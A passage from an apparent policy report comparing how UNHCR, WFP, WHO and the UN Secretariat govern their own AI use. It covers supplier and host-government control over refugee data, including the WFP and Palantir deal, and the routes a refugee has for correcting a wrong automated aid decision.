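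Critics can reply that a good policy doesn't help the people affected if nobody can enforce it. A refugee can't take the model policy to court, for the reasons given in the previous section. UN Today (2026) reported that even the Joint Inspection Unit, which examines organizations across the UN system, can't issue binding instructions and relies on its credibility with their governing bodies. An organization that ignores the policy therefore risks only some embarrassment if someone finds out.

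Different mandates are a good reason for different risk levels, which the model policy already has, but they don't explain why keeping an inventory or telling people about a decision should be optional. UN organizations have accepted common accounting standards despite their different mandates. The General Assembly approved one set of standards for financial statements across the UN system, and a task force of 27 organizations monitors how they are followed. WHO and WFP are both expected to keep proper accounts, even though they spend their money on very different things.

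A more modest precedent is the management committee's minimum standard for making public websites accessible to people with disabilities, which organizations are to report on using a specific indicator. Outsiders can't enforce it either, but the reporting makes it harder for an organization to ignore the standard unnoticed.

The planned AI baseline could work the same way without changes to the treaties. Each organization would report every year how many high-risk systems it runs, who tested them, and how many people lost aid after being wrongly flagged. Governing bodies could then ask why one agency had tested all its systems and another none. The last figure would be the hardest to collect, but the most useful to a board for judging whether the rules are working.

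## What have UNHCR, WFP, WHO and others adopted for themselves?

Until the UN system has a common baseline, Rahel's position depends on which organization holds her file. UNHCR gives her the strongest rights, but they come from a data protection policy, and its newer AI document mostly sets out intentions. WFP, which pays the family, published an AI strategy before it had written rules for managing the risks. Some of the UN's strictest AI rules concern peacekeepers' pictures and videos.

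### UNHCR's binding policy covers data

UNHCR's *General Policy on Personal Data Protection and Privacy* (2022) is mandatory for all the agency's personnel and also covers companies and charities that handle personal data on UNHCR's instructions. It lets Rahel ask what data UNHCR holds about her, get access to it and have mistakes corrected. She can also have data deleted once UNHCR no longer needs it, and object to its use for reasons specific to her situation. The policy took effect for refugees at the end of 2022, three years before it was due to cover staff and donors.

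UNHCR can refuse a request because it would obstruct the purpose for which the agency uses the data, or in order to protect its "overriding operational needs". It must refuse in writing, so Rahel would at least have a written decision to dispute. The High Commissioner, who heads the agency, can also authorize temporary departures from the policy in a declared emergency, when staff may be registering thousands of people quickly.

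UNHCR's policy restricts decisions that software makes without human review and that seriously harm a person's interests. UNHCR may make such decisions only if the person consents, a contract makes them necessary, or a rule explicitly authorizes them. That rule can be one of UNHCR's own administrative instructions, so the agency can authorize these decisions itself.

The definition is also narrow, because it excludes any decision that a person reviews or intervenes in. After the false match, a caseworker left a summons for Letay. UNHCR could call that an intervention, even though nobody had compared the two women's photographs.

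A binding rule requires UNHCR to tell people at registration whether it will make automated decisions that significantly affect them. The UN's 2022 principles, which are not binding, also cover decisions that AI only informs. In most of the uses UNHCR describes, a person acts on an AI-generated flag or transcript, so only the 2022 principles apply.

UNHCR's policy requires a data protection impact assessment when the agency's use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Staff must consider the assessment's recommendations before deciding what to do, but they don't have to follow them. Biometric data requires extra safeguards, and staff may choose an impact assessment as one of them. The policy doesn't cover anonymized data, so it would not require an assessment for a displacement forecast built on such data, even if the forecast could lead a government to close its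 border.

UNHCR's AI Approach of August 2025 calls for an AI impact assessment at the initial planning stage, whether or not the system uses personal data. UNHCR also wants training data checked for bias, systems monitored after launch, and refugees involved in design and testing. But the document's stated purpose is "to articulate UNHCR's position", so a project manager who skipped the AI assessment would not be breaking a rule, as they would by skipping a required data protection assessment.

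The Approach lists the UN's 2022 principles and the human rights guidance among the frameworks UNHCR will follow. It does not list the model policy of October 2024, although UNHCR's deputy head opened the discussion when the UN's management committee adopted that policy.

### Who checks a new tool at UNHCR?

A UNHCR team that wants to introduce a new AI model, for example to flag irregular records, can first try it in a closed test environment run by the agency's Innovation Service. The Architecture Review Board then checks whether the model is secure, works with UNHCR's other systems and can handle more users. The Transformation Governance Board oversees the agency's digital projects, including AI, and a High-level AI Working Group gives strategic direction. A separate group of senior managers and technical experts discusses new technologies.

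Offices can also enter AI risks in the operational risk register, which is part of a mandatory review. The chief information security officer keeps a register of all software applications, including those that use AI, to check their cybersecurity.

The Architecture Review Board has the most concrete task, but it examines the technology, not the effect on refugees. The hypothetical model that wrongly flags 4,950 honest records could easily pass its review if it was secure and connected properly to proGres. The false flags should come up in the impact assessment, but the Approach doesn't specify which body reads that assessment or who can reject a tool because of it. The false flags might also appear in the risk register, if someone in the office enters them.

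In August 2025, UNHCR was still setting up a dedicated function to coordinate and oversee this work. UNHCR's web summary of the Approach also describes AI governance as "being built" and doesn't mention the function, so it is unclear whether anyone has taken on the job.

Responsibility is clearer under the 2022 data policy. Each set of personal data has a controller, usually the most senior staff member with authority over how UNHCR uses it. Controllers must keep an inventory of the data and report every year on how they comply. A chief data protection officer advises and monitors them independently. A controller could therefore stop the flagging model by cutting off its data, but the same manager may be relying on the model to show donors that fraud is under control.

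### WFP's strategy came before its risk framework

WFP begins the annex on AI governance and risk in its 2025 to 2027 strategy by admitting that the framework "has not yet been established". It did not yet have the teams that were meant to test models, manage risks and check compliance, and it had not yet divided the work between headquarters and the field.

Under WFP's planned framework, an independent team would test each model for accuracy, reliability and fairness before launch. WFP would monitor the model afterwards, including its effects on women and people with disabilities. A committee on digital business and technology would oversee the work. WFP would also plan how to retire old models without disrupting operations.

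WFP's timetable is more worrying. It planned to launch pilots in the first year and fast-track some of them to wider use, but it would not define roles and responsibilities until the second year, when it also wanted to build AI into everyday operations. A 2024 assessment placed WFP at level 2, "Experimenting", and it aims to reach level 4, "Transforming", within three years. If a tool spreads to 20 country offices before anyone is responsible for testing it, withdrawing it will be much harder than ending a pilot in one office.

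WFP did have some rules in the meantime. It had adopted the UN's 2022 principles, it had a privacy office, and in 2025 it issued interim guidance on AI for its employees. But a footnote in a WFP (2025) brief on AI in evaluations marks that guidance "internal only". The guidance may be detailed, but refugees and donors can't check whether it requires an impact assessment. WFP may need to keep some security details private, but it could publish the rest, as UNHCR and the Secretariat have published some of their own AI documents.

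WFP's evaluation brief publishes precise rules for consultants who evaluate its programmes. They need written approval from WFP's evaluation office before they use AI, and they must explain the planned use in their first report. A person must check any AI analysis before it counts as evidence. Consultants may not use commercial generative AI tools that store data outside WFP's systems or the consultants' own. The strategy has no rules this specific for the formulas used to decide who gets food.

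Another annex lists 21 AI tools and projects, including HungerMap and the damage-mapping tool DEEP. Five are for staff security, including one that uses AI-generated avatars to give briefings. A tool called NEMO helps to collect complaints from hotlines and monitor their quality. If Rahel phoned WFP about payments that were missing because of a mistake by other software, AI might help to process her complaint.

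The list leaves out SCOPE's biometric matching and the formulas that rank households. WFP defines AI as the development of systems that can do tasks that usually require human intelligence. Staff could easily conclude that regression formulas like these don't qualify, so the finished risk framework might leave them out too.

### WHO advises others and its own staff separately

Much of what WHO publishes on AI is for governments and companies. In January 2024, it advised governments to require independent audits of large AI models in wide use in health care, and to require that the results be published. This advice isn't binding on governments and doesn't set rules for WHO's own staff. Less than three months later, WHO released SARAH, the chatbot that gave outdated health information. Under the January advice, a government that put such a tool into wide use should have had outsiders audit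 it and publish their findings.

WHO has a separate text for its staff, *Guidance on using Artificial Intelligence in the workplace* (2025). It covers general-purpose and generative AI and applies to everyone who works for WHO, including contractors. It also applies to personal devices used for work, which is wise, since a rule for office computers alone would push people towards their phones.

According to WHO's short public summary, the note is meant to help staff use AI responsibly and in line with the organization's code of ethics. The summary doesn't mention impact assessments, a list of systems or complaints from the public. Advice on using a chatbot at work also differs from rules for releasing one to the public. Even if employees followed every instruction about checking answers and protecting data, WHO could still launch another public chatbot like SARAH without enough testing.

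The ICRC, which is outside the UN system, also has both a policy on its own use of AI, published in 2024, and a chapter on AI in its handbook on data protection for aid organizations. Vinck and Pham cite that chapter in *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* and warn that the digital trails of aid work can expose people to surveillance. The ICRC's own data breach gave it a strong reason to take this risk seriously. Unlike UNHCR staff, ICRC staff don't have to work out how a common UN text fits with their own organization's policy.

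### The Secretariat's rules on chatbots and pictures

In March 2024, the Secretary-General issued a data protection policy for the Secretariat as a bulletin, which is binding on staff. A year later, the head of technology sent staff the United Nations' *Updated UN Guidance on the Use of AI Tools at Work* (2025). Under this guidance, Microsoft's Copilot Chat was the only free chatbot they could use for everyday work, and they were not to use personal accounts with other AI services. Under its terms for work accounts, Microsoft does not train its models on data from those accounts.

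Staff may enter confidential information into Copilot Chat, but not information classified as strictly confidential. A human rights officer could therefore upload a witness interview marked "confidential" to have it summarized. The witness's safety would then depend partly on whether someone had classified the interview correctly.

The guidance makes users responsible for checking what the chatbot produces. This works for an email, which the sender can read before sending. It works less well for the custom AI agents that teams can also build with Microsoft's software, because a colleague who uses an agent every day may have no way to test it. The guidance requires security controls for these agents but doesn't mention an impact assessment.

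The rules for peacekeeping are much stricter, but they cover only images, video and sound. The UN Department of Peace Operations' *The Use of AI-Generated Audiovisual Content* (2026) has been mandatory since 1 June 2026 for the department's staff, soldiers and police on peacekeeping missions, and outside companies that make material for them. It bans AI-generated content that people could mistake for a real recording, with an exception for internal training. One test is whether someone in a mission's host country might be fooled, and staff who aren't sure should not use the content.

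An AI-generated cartoon of a displaced family is allowed only if real photographs would put someone at risk, experts have been consulted and the picture is clearly labeled. The head of the mission, or of the department at headquarters, must approve the idea in advance and the finished picture before release. The request must explain the risks, why an AI-generated image is necessary and who is responsible for it.

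Under these rules, a mission could not publish a lifelike version of Amina, the invented refugee. The rules are less clear on whether peacekeepers could practise negotiating with a lifelike Abdalla, the invented commander. The main text allows realistic AI content in internal training, but the checklist at the end prohibits it for sensitive topics such as violence, protest and displacement. Most useful exercises for peacekeepers would involve at least one of these. The department is due to review the procedure by June 2027 and could clarify this then.

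The procedure does not apply to AI that analyses data. It requires a mission chief's approval for a cartoon of displaced people but not for a model that predicts which villages armed groups will attack, even though a wrong prediction could lead to deaths. Detailed rules may have come first for fake pictures because they are easier to define and ban and can quickly damage the UN's reputation.

### How the rules compare

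| | UNHCR | WFP | WHO | UN Secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding on staff? | Data policy yes, AI Approach no | AI strategy no | Workplace guidance | Data bulletin and peacekeeping procedure yes |
| Public? | Yes | Strategy yes, interim guidance no | Summary | Yes |
| Impact assessment before use? | Required for high-risk personal data, intended for AI generally | Planned | Not in the summary | Required for some AI-generated images |
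| Who can stop a system? | Controller of the data | Not yet settled | Not in the summary | Head of department or mission, for AI images |
| Public list of systems? | Main uses, in the AI Approach | 21 tools, in the strategy | ITU's list | ITU's list |
| Rights of affected people | Information, access, correction, deletion, objection | 2022 principles, with no procedure in the strategy | Not in the summary | Not in the guidance on AI tools |

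None of the lists is a complete register. UNHCR's list describes the uses the agency considers most promising, and ITU's has the gaps noted earlier. Nobody could use any of them to find out whether a particular model had scored Rahel's family.

Vinck and Pham argue that affected people should be able to challenge decisions and also to refuse some uses of AI altogether. The closest thing in the table to a right of refusal is the right to object under UNHCR's data policy. Rahel could use it to ask UNHCR to keep her record out of the fraud model, but UNHCR would decide whether her reasons were legitimate. She could also complain and ask for a further review, but the controller of her data would be the first to consider the complaint.

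### Staff who use AI without approval

An aid worker can use a commercial chatbot without telling anyone, so no architecture board reviews the use and no one records it in a risk register. This is usually called shadow AI. The most often quoted figures come from *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025?* (2025), a survey by the Humanitarian Leadership Academy, a training organization, and the non-profit Data Friendly Space. Among 2,539 respondents in 144 countries and territories, 93 percent had at least tried AI tools in their work, but only 22 percent said their organization had a formal AI policy.

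Most respondents worked for international or local charities, so these percentages do not describe UN agencies. Anyone who felt connected to the humanitarian sector could answer, and about 46 percent of respondents worked in sub-Saharan Africa. The organizers recruited through newsletters, social media and their own networks, including an online learning platform, and acknowledge that this probably attracted people who were more comfortable with technology than most aid workers. Data Friendly Space also owns an AI platform for the sector, so it has a stake in the subject.

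A second survey, in January 2026, separated answers by type of employer. Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports that 39 percent of respondents from UN agencies said their organization had a formal AI policy, compared with 31 percent at international charities and 13 percent at local organizations. Overall, 23 percent of the 1,729 respondents reported a policy, up 1.5 percentage points from 2025. Neither survey used a random sample, and a rise this small could be due to chance even if both had.

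The 39 percent is a share of people, not agencies. Two colleagues at UNHCR could give different answers because only one of them has heard of the AI Approach, or because they disagree about whether it counts as a policy. The figure therefore can't establish how many UN agencies have rules, but it suggests that many of their staff don't know of any.

Neither survey measured how often staff break their organization's rules. The 2025 report cites a finding that 38 percent of employees share sensitive work information with AI tools without permission, but that comes from research on other industries. The organizers also interviewed six aid workers. Most of those from international charities and UN agencies would speak only anonymously, and one worried about not being authorized to discuss AI.

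Staff may also use outside tools because the approved ones are worse or don't exist. An interviewee in Lebanon had spent their own money to build an AI agent that was safer for sensitive data. According to Vinck and Pham, asking people under pressure to give up useful tools without a safe alternative "is not a governance policy". Vinck and Pham have a stake in this because they co-founded KoboToolbox, a data collection platform that is adding AI features, but their argument is convincing. The Secretariat was right to offer an approved chatbot when it banned the others. Smith (2026) reported in *UN agencies embrace AI as budgets fall and staff demand rises* that demand from staff is one reason UN agencies are expanding their use of AI.

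Even careful use of AI can affect who gets aid. An interviewee at an international charity in Yemen had used AI to create a spreadsheet that removes duplicate entries from a list of aid recipients. The team protected people's data by keeping the list out of the chatbot. But if the spreadsheet deleted the entry for one of two women with the same name, her family could lose its aid, as Rahel's did, and the charity might have no record that AI was involved.

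## How much control do technology suppliers and governments have?

UN agencies also put records on outside companies' computers deliberately. According to its AI strategy, the World Food Programme (WFP) runs its systems on several commercial clouds as well as its own machines. It also gives staff Microsoft's Copilot and uses Google's Vertex AI to search its intranet, according to the same document. WFP has legal immunity, but its suppliers have none of their own. A court can order them to hand over data, and a government can forbid them to serve a customer.

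### Following one record

Suppose UNHCR stores the transcript of Rahel's status interview on an American cloud company's servers and sends the text to a second American company, whose language model summarizes it.

| Where the record is | Who could read it | Who could be ordered to disclose it | Who could cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNHCR office | Authorized staff | Nobody, unless UNHCR consents | The host government, by closing the office or its internet connection |
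| Cloud company | The company's engineers, if it holds the encryption keys | The cloud company | The company, or a government with power over it |
| Language-model company | Its systems, and any staff who check for misuse | The model company, while it keeps a copy | The company, or a government with power over it |

In law, the transcript stays protected even when a cloud company holds it, because the 1946 Convention makes UN property immune "by whomsoever held". But a US prosecutor would send any order for it to that company. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, requires a provider subject to US jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the server is in another country. UNHCR can assert its immunity only if it learns of the order in time. A US judge should then accept the claim, because the United States has joined the convention.

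Other organizations have less legal protection. WHO's protection in the United States comes mainly from the 1945 law on international organizations, which lets the president withdraw an organization's privileges. The International Criminal Court has never had privileges under that law.

Apart from the risk of disclosure, an international organization can lose access to technology if a government bans its country's companies from serving it. Immunity stops a government from suing or searching the UN, but it doesn't give the UN a right to buy software, and such a ban applies to the companies rather than the organization.

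### What a contract can secure

A good contract would require the company to tell UNHCR about any legal demand before answering it, and to contest the demand in court. But the company may be unable to give that notice, because US judges can forbid a provider from telling its customer about an order.

Storing data outside the United States may not keep it from US authorities. In June 2025, Microsoft's legal director in France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement, though he said it had never happened. Location still matters for other governments' access. For example, the police in the country where Rahel applied for asylum can't reach a server in Geneva.

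Encryption is stronger because it doesn't depend on the company's willingness to resist. If only UNHCR holds the keys, the cloud company can hand over only scrambled text. This works well for storage but badly for AI, because a language model ordinarily needs readable text. Once UNHCR sends Rahel's transcript for a summary, the model company has a readable copy. Some processor chips reduce this exposure by keeping data encrypted in memory while they work on it. The simplest protection is a short retention period, because a company can't disclose a copy it has already deleted. Model suppliers often keep customers' text for some weeks to check for misuse, unless the customer negotiates a shorter period.

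A ban on training needs careful wording. A company could respect a ban on training its models on Rahel's words but still learn from usage logs or staff corrections to the summaries, and call this "improving the service". The ban also has to apply from the first day, because removing one person's data from a finished model is very hard.

Audit rights let a customer check that the company keeps these promises. Large cloud companies usually offer certificates from outside auditors instead of letting customers inspect their operations, and a small UN agency has little power to insist on more. Exit terms are the last protection. They give a departing customer its data in a usable format, a period of continued service and proof that the company has deleted the data. Staff would also have to rebuild the rules, links and reports they created in the supplier's software, which is often harder than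 copying the data.

Each of these clauses works only if someone asks for it. In 2019, WFP's auditors found that the agency had no complete inventory of its outside suppliers and their risks. A later WFP audit found significant progress but still no comprehensive system for managing these risks, and the legal unit reviewed security and confidentiality terms only "when requested". According to WFP, auditors concluded in 2023 that recipients' data was also at risk of privacy and security breaches when charities processed it for the agency.

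No contract can override a law that binds the company. If the company breaks its promise, UNHCR may win damages in arbitration, but only long after someone has read the transcript.

### WFP and Palantir

In February 2019, WFP announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data-analytics company whose customers include armed forces, police and intelligence agencies. Palantir's Foundry software would combine data from across WFP, mainly to make buying and moving food cheaper. Privacy International's *World Food Programme signs Palantir to provide data analytics* describes a five-year deal worth $45 million. Palantir seems to have donated most of that. *DROP PALANTIR* (2026), a critical open letter from the Global Digital Justice Forum, calls the agreement "pro bono" and counts only $2.5 million in WFP contracts with the company for related support between 2017 and 2024.

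In its announcement, WFP gave large savings as a reason for the deal. It said Optimus, its tool for comparing the cost, source and nutritional value of foods, had saved more than $30 million and could eventually save as much as $100 million a year. In Iraq, Optimus had cut the cost of a food basket by more than 10 percent through small changes, such as replacing one food with a similar one. Palantir had supported Optimus in a pilot, but WFP didn't separate the company's contribution from its own, so the $30 million is a poor guide to what WFP would lose by ending the deal.

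Sixty-five organizations and individuals signed a letter of concern about WFP's deal with Palantir, according to Privacy International's *One of the UN's largest aid programmes just signed a deal*. Privacy International itself objected on grounds of neutrality, because Palantir has close ties to a government that is a party to many of the conflicts WFP works in. The letter, Responsible Data's *Open Letter to WFP re* (2019), argued that WFP's promise to share no identifying information offered little protection. Even without names, a record of six rations delivered to an unmarked site near a front line could reveal where six families are hiding. The signatories also feared that software for flagging "potential misuse" would carry over biases from Palantir's work for other customers, and they asked who would own the models and analyses.

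WFP said in 2019 that it would keep full control of its data. WFP director Jean-Martin Bauer more recently told a session of the UN Committee on World Food Security that no "beneficiary data" passes through the Palantir software. The campaign group Tech for Bad disputes this, citing WFP's reporting that DOTS, a logistics platform built on Palantir's Foundry, was among the key applications used with SCOPE for "data reconciliation".

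Both could be right. Privacy International's *World Food Programme expand Palantir partnership* reports that the system holds recipients' data in aggregate form. SCOPE could send DOTS the number of rations collected at each site, without names, so that staff can compare it with what the trucks delivered. WFP could settle the question by publishing the list of data fields that pass between the two systems.

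The most serious criticism comes from WFP's own auditors, in an August 2025 report that later leaked. According to excerpts quoted by Global Digital Justice Forum, they found that privacy concerns about DOTS "have not been adequately addressed" and that WFP had no "clearly defined exit strategy". A 2020 legal review had reportedly flagged wording that let Palantir "utilise data for performance improvement". Such wording can undo a ban on training, but outsiders can't tell how far it reaches without the contract.

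WFP has nevertheless stayed with Palantir. Kimery (2026), in *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks*, reported on 10 August 2026 that WFP was preparing to renew. In a petition the next day, *Tell the UN World Food Programme* (2026), Tech for Bad expected WFP to sign a new five-year contract that month, while the September open letter dates the renewal to July. On either date, the partnership would last until 2031. Martin and Tsui, in *Undoing Platform Humanitarianism*, take the partnership's survival as a sign that public objections can't stop such deals. The missing exit plan probably helps explain it too, since every year of use gives WFP more to rebuild if it leaves.

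There is good evidence of secrecy and weak planning, but none that Palantir misused the data. The open letter acknowledges that there is no proof of anyone using the data to restrict civilians' access to food.

WFP's largest known data loss occurred in May 2026, when attackers got into a portal where people in Gaza registered for aid. The breach exposed the names, identity numbers, phone numbers and locations of about 600,000 households, according to *Uncovering the Humanitarian and Nonprofit Sector's AI Governance Crisis* (Nhando, 2026). WFP told reporters that SCOPE was not affected, according to The African Mirror's *Data of 600000 Gaza households exposed in WFP cyber attack*, and it denied that the breach had any connection with Palantir's software. If that is correct, ending the partnership with Palantir would not have protected these families.

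### The International Criminal Court and Microsoft

In February 2025, President Trump authorized sanctions on the International Criminal Court over its investigations of Americans and Israelis. The court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first person sanctioned. US companies generally may not provide services to sanctioned people.

That May, AP reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss service. Microsoft replied that it had at no point stopped or suspended its services to the Court, but said it had been in contact with the Court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. The two accounts are largely compatible, since the Court kept its software and Khan lost his account. Neither Microsoft nor the Court has publicly explained who disconnected him, or whether Microsoft would have done so if the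 Court had refused.

In October 2025, the International Criminal Court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German state. The Court will still depend on a supplier, but one owned by a member state. Because the code is published, another company could take it over if the supplier failed.

This case involved email and documents, not an AI system. An AI service would in some ways be harder to replace. Khan could open a new account in minutes. If UNHCR lost the model that summarizes its interviews, it could quickly connect another, but the new model would make different mistakes, so staff would have to repeat the accuracy tests in every language before relying on it.

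In June 2026, the US government cut off non-American users from Fable, a powerful model made by Anthropic, according to AFP's *French spies drop AI giant Palantir over US overreliance fears* (2026). Most UN staff are not American, so a restriction like this could disable a UN tool even if it wasn't aimed at the UN. France's domestic intelligence agency decided to drop Palantir the following week, and the French government announced €655 million of public investment in the country's own AI. No UN agency has money on that scale to replace its suppliers.

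Suppliers can promise to resist government orders to cut off service. In April 2025, Microsoft promised to fight in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to include this commitment in its contracts with European governments. UN agencies could ask for the same clause. It would be more useful against an order aimed at a whole organization than for a single sanctioned official, because the company would risk penalties for every day it kept the official's account open.

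### What host states can demand

Governments have legitimate reasons to want data about refugees, because they issue residence papers and work permits and, in many countries, decide who is a refugee. They also control visas for aid workers, customs clearance and permission to travel. A government that wants a list of names can therefore pressure UNHCR by holding up aid deliveries, without interfering with its archives.

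Israel has used its control over access in this way with private charities. At the end of 2025, it told 37 aid groups that they would lose permission to work in Gaza and the West Bank because they had not met new registration rules, which included giving details of their Palestinian staff. A UN agency could object to such a demand on stronger legal grounds because it has immunity, but it would still depend on Israel to let its trucks through.

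Governments can also prevent agencies from collecting data. A global report on food crises found no usable data on acute hunger for 18 of the 65 countries and territories it selected, according to the World Bank. About 44 million people lived in crisis-affected areas of those countries in 2025. Governments are responsible for only part of this gap, which the report attributes to restrictions on collecting or sharing data, a lack of money and low priority.

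Agencies use data-sharing agreements to try to limit what governments receive. A careful agreement for Rahel's family would list the fields the government gets, such as names, dates of birth and registration numbers, and leave out her account of the soldiers' raid. It would also state the purpose, set a deletion date and require the government to report leaks. The Rohingya case shows why it should also ban the government from passing the data to the country she fled.

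The agreement is hard to enforce. If a ministry breaks it, UNHCR can complain and stop sending updates, but it can't retrieve the files it has already sent. A safer design lets officials query the database without receiving a copy. A clerk enters Rahel's registration number and learns only whether it is valid. UNHCR can see who is searching for what and shut off access if someone starts looking up hundreds of political activists.

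An agency that refuses to share any data with the government can harm the people it serves. Without a recognized registration, Rahel might be unable to rent a room or get a SIM card, and police could treat her as an illegal immigrant. If the government responds by suspending food distributions, thousands of families lose food to protect data that many of them might willingly have shared. In Yemen, WFP itself stopped the food because it could not get the data it wanted. In either case, people need to know beforehand what data the government will receive and what happens to them if they refuse.

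### What donors can demand

Donors rarely need the names of aid recipients, because they can make funding conditional on checks and leave the agency to collect the data. The United States supplied nearly half of the World Food Programme's (WFP) funding in 2024, and many of the main cloud and AI companies are American, so the US government has influence over both WFP's budget and its suppliers.

In Ethiopia, for example, the US aid agency stopped its food aid in June 2023 over the same diversion of supplies that led WFP to suspend its own. It resumed deliveries across the country that December, after aid organizations agreed to stricter registration and the Ethiopian government agreed to give up its role in storing and distributing the food. The US had a strong case for stopping, since large amounts of food had gone missing, but hungry people who had taken nothing went without American food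 for months during the negotiations.

To reassure donors without waiting to be asked, UNHCR is exploring AI that would immediately flag irregular payments, particularly in its cash programmes. It presents this as a way to safeguard donors' contributions. The tool would need the same tests for false flags as the models that check refugees' records.

Some donors also want agencies to compare names with lists of sanctioned people or suspected terrorists. Agencies routinely check suppliers and partner charities this way, but checking the people who receive food is much more controversial, because humanitarian principles require agencies to give aid according to need. The matching is also inaccurate. Suppose ten of a million recipients are on such a list, and 0.2 percent of the others have a similar enough name and birth year to match. The software would flag about 2,000 people who are not on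 the list, along with the ten who are.

Sanctions rules are less strict than many aid workers assume. Since December 2022, a UN Security Council resolution has exempted humanitarian aid from the Council's own asset freezes, and European Commission guidance doesn't require aid organizations to screen people they have identified as being in need. National sanctions and individual grant agreements can still be stricter. An agency that refuses a stricter clause in a grant agreement may lose the money it would have used to feed people.

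### In-house, open-source or shared?

An organization that runs a model on its own servers removes both outside companies from Rahel's table, but it also takes over their work, including repairing the machines at night and installing security updates. The ICRC's breach began with an update nobody had installed. WFP admits it struggles to compete for AI specialists, and UNHCR has just lost a quarter of its staff.

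The cost per use of running an AI service in-house depends heavily on volume. If the servers and engineers for a transcription service cost $1 million a year, transcribing each of UNHCR's 25,000 annual status interviews would cost $40, while a commercial service might charge a few dollars. The difference is small compared with the salaries of the interviewer and the interpreter, and it may be worth paying to protect a record that could get someone killed if it leaked, but it would be a waste of money for translating press releases.

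Open-source software reduces the risk of being cut off, because a supplier can't withdraw a copy that UNHCR has already downloaded. UNHCR prefers it "whenever feasible", and WFP wants systems built from parts that it can replace without depending on one vendor. But open-source software still needs paid support. If UNHCR runs an open model on an American cloud, it can move the model elsewhere after a cut-off, but the cloud company can still be ordered to disclose the data it holds.

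UNHCR's other safeguard is to vet companies in two stages, with strict criteria for exclusion. But it also invites leading technology corporations to contribute money and staff to its AI projects. Donated help is hard to refuse when budgets are falling, but WFP's experience with Palantir is a reason to agree on how the arrangement can end before accepting it.

Organizations could spread the expense by sharing a transcription service. If ten organizations with similar workloads did so and the total cost rose to $2 million, each interview would cost $8. The UN's shared computing centre, UNICC, could run the service. Through it, the organizations could also negotiate better terms for whatever they still had to buy.

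However, one breach or breakdown could affect all ten organizations. A single store of refugee files and medical records would attract attackers, so each organization should keep its own database and encryption keys. The organizations would also have to agree on budgets and priorities, which is slow when each answers to a different board.

It would make sense for agencies to reduce their reliance on outside suppliers first for asylum transcripts, biometric templates and fraud flags, where disclosure or a sudden cut-off would do the most harm, and to keep buying ordinary office tools. Whatever they choose, they also need a way to work without their AI systems. A country office could test this once a year by switching off the outside service for a day and paying families from a list saved the night before.

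## Who can review a wrong decision and correct it?

A saved payment list would not help Rahel's family, because the false match has already removed them from it. To get back on the list, Rahel has to find someone who can see the match and has the authority to overrule it. She can try the help desk, appeal the aid decision, request the data, or go to UNHCR's Inspector General or a national court.

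### The help desk

Rahel calls a WFP hotline. The operator may see that the payments have stopped but not why, because the match is in UNHCR's system. If all goes well, the operator passes the case to UNHCR, a caseworker compares the two women's records, and payments resume within days. This is the quickest route, and most mistakes of this kind should be corrected this way.

The usual obstacles to correcting a wrong decision are administrative. WFP's auditors examined 19 country operations in 2025 and often found large backlogs of unresolved complaints and no one clearly responsible for each case, according to WFP's *Annual report of the Inspector General* (2026). The problems were worst in six countries, including Haiti, Sudan and Yemen. Lebanon, which had a national call centre, did better. Unclear responsibility is especially bad for Rahel, because WFP pays her family but UNHCR holds the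 record that stopped the payments.

When someone challenges a decision, the staff who respond work for the agencies or for charities under contract to them. The UN's 2022 AI principles say the person should get reasons for the decision, but the principles aren't binding, and an operator's promise to fix the problem doesn't oblige anyone to do so.

### An appeal against losing aid

Many aid programmes let families appeal, usually to agency staff or to a committee the agency set up. The rules vary by programme, and the World Food Programme (WFP) only partly accepted its evaluators' recommendation on appeals.

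These appeals mostly deal with whether a family is poor enough to qualify. Rahel could correct the number of people in her household or report that her mother is ill, but nobody has disputed either. If the form has no space to say that her mother has been confused with someone else, the reviewer may recalculate the score, find that the family still qualifies, and leave the block in place. Rahel could also miss the deadline, because the summons went to her old district and she doesn't know there is a decision to appeal.

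UNHCR has a better procedure for refusing refugee status. Its procedural standards call for written reasons and an appeal to an officer who did not make the original decision. That officer still works for UNHCR but isn't defending their own work. Losing food money can harm a family within days, so a decision to cut it should arguably carry at least as much protection.

### A request for the data

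UNHCR's data protection policy gives the family its strongest formal right. Letay should make the request for her record and for a correction, because the fingerprints are hers. The request could reveal the match, which the hotline and the appeal might not do. But the data controller decides first, and no outside regulator can overrule UNHCR if it refuses.

Winning would correct the record but might not restore the money. UNHCR would still have to tell WFP, and WFP would have to decide whether to make up the missed payments. A separate request to WFP could be slow. WFP's auditors found that data protection practices varied widely between country offices, that WFP had removed its regional data protection leads in 2025, and that its privacy office mostly reacted to problems because it lacked resources.

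### The Inspector General

UNHCR's Inspector General's Office investigates misconduct, so it would be the right place to complain if a clerk had demanded a bribe to clear the match. The office registered 2,011 misconduct complaints in the year to June 2025, of which 109 concerned fraud over access to services or aid, according to UNHCR's *Report on activities of the Inspector General's Office* (2025).

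According to UNHCR's vacancy notice *Inspector General*, the Inspector General manages the office independently but reports directly to the High Commissioner. The office is therefore independent of the manager of Rahel's registration centre, but not of UNHCR.

A false match usually involves no misconduct, so UNHCR's Inspector General's Office would probably refer a complaint about one elsewhere. UNHCR's *Oral update on the work of the Inspector General's Office* (2026) reports that the office registered 1,816 misconduct complaints in 2025. It closed 37 percent after an initial assessment, referred nearly 50 percent to others because they fell outside its remit, and investigated nearly 10 percent.

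Between 2022 and 2024, the Inspector General's Office referred 417 complaints about partner organizations to the partners themselves or to the UNHCR unit that oversees them. In its 2026 audit of fraud controls, OIOS found that follow-up was inadequate and that there was little information on what the recipients had done. The office replied that it had since put the information in one spreadsheet, and it considers the problem solved.

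Even a successful investigation would not restore the family's income. Investigators send confirmed cases to the managers who handle discipline, and the High Commissioner decides on the sanction. The clerk could lose his job without anyone correcting Letay's record.

### Courts and tribunals

A national judge would be independent and would give reasons, but would almost certainly dismiss a claim against UNHCR because of its immunity. Rahel would have a better chance if the host government had made the decision, as in the Kenyan cases.

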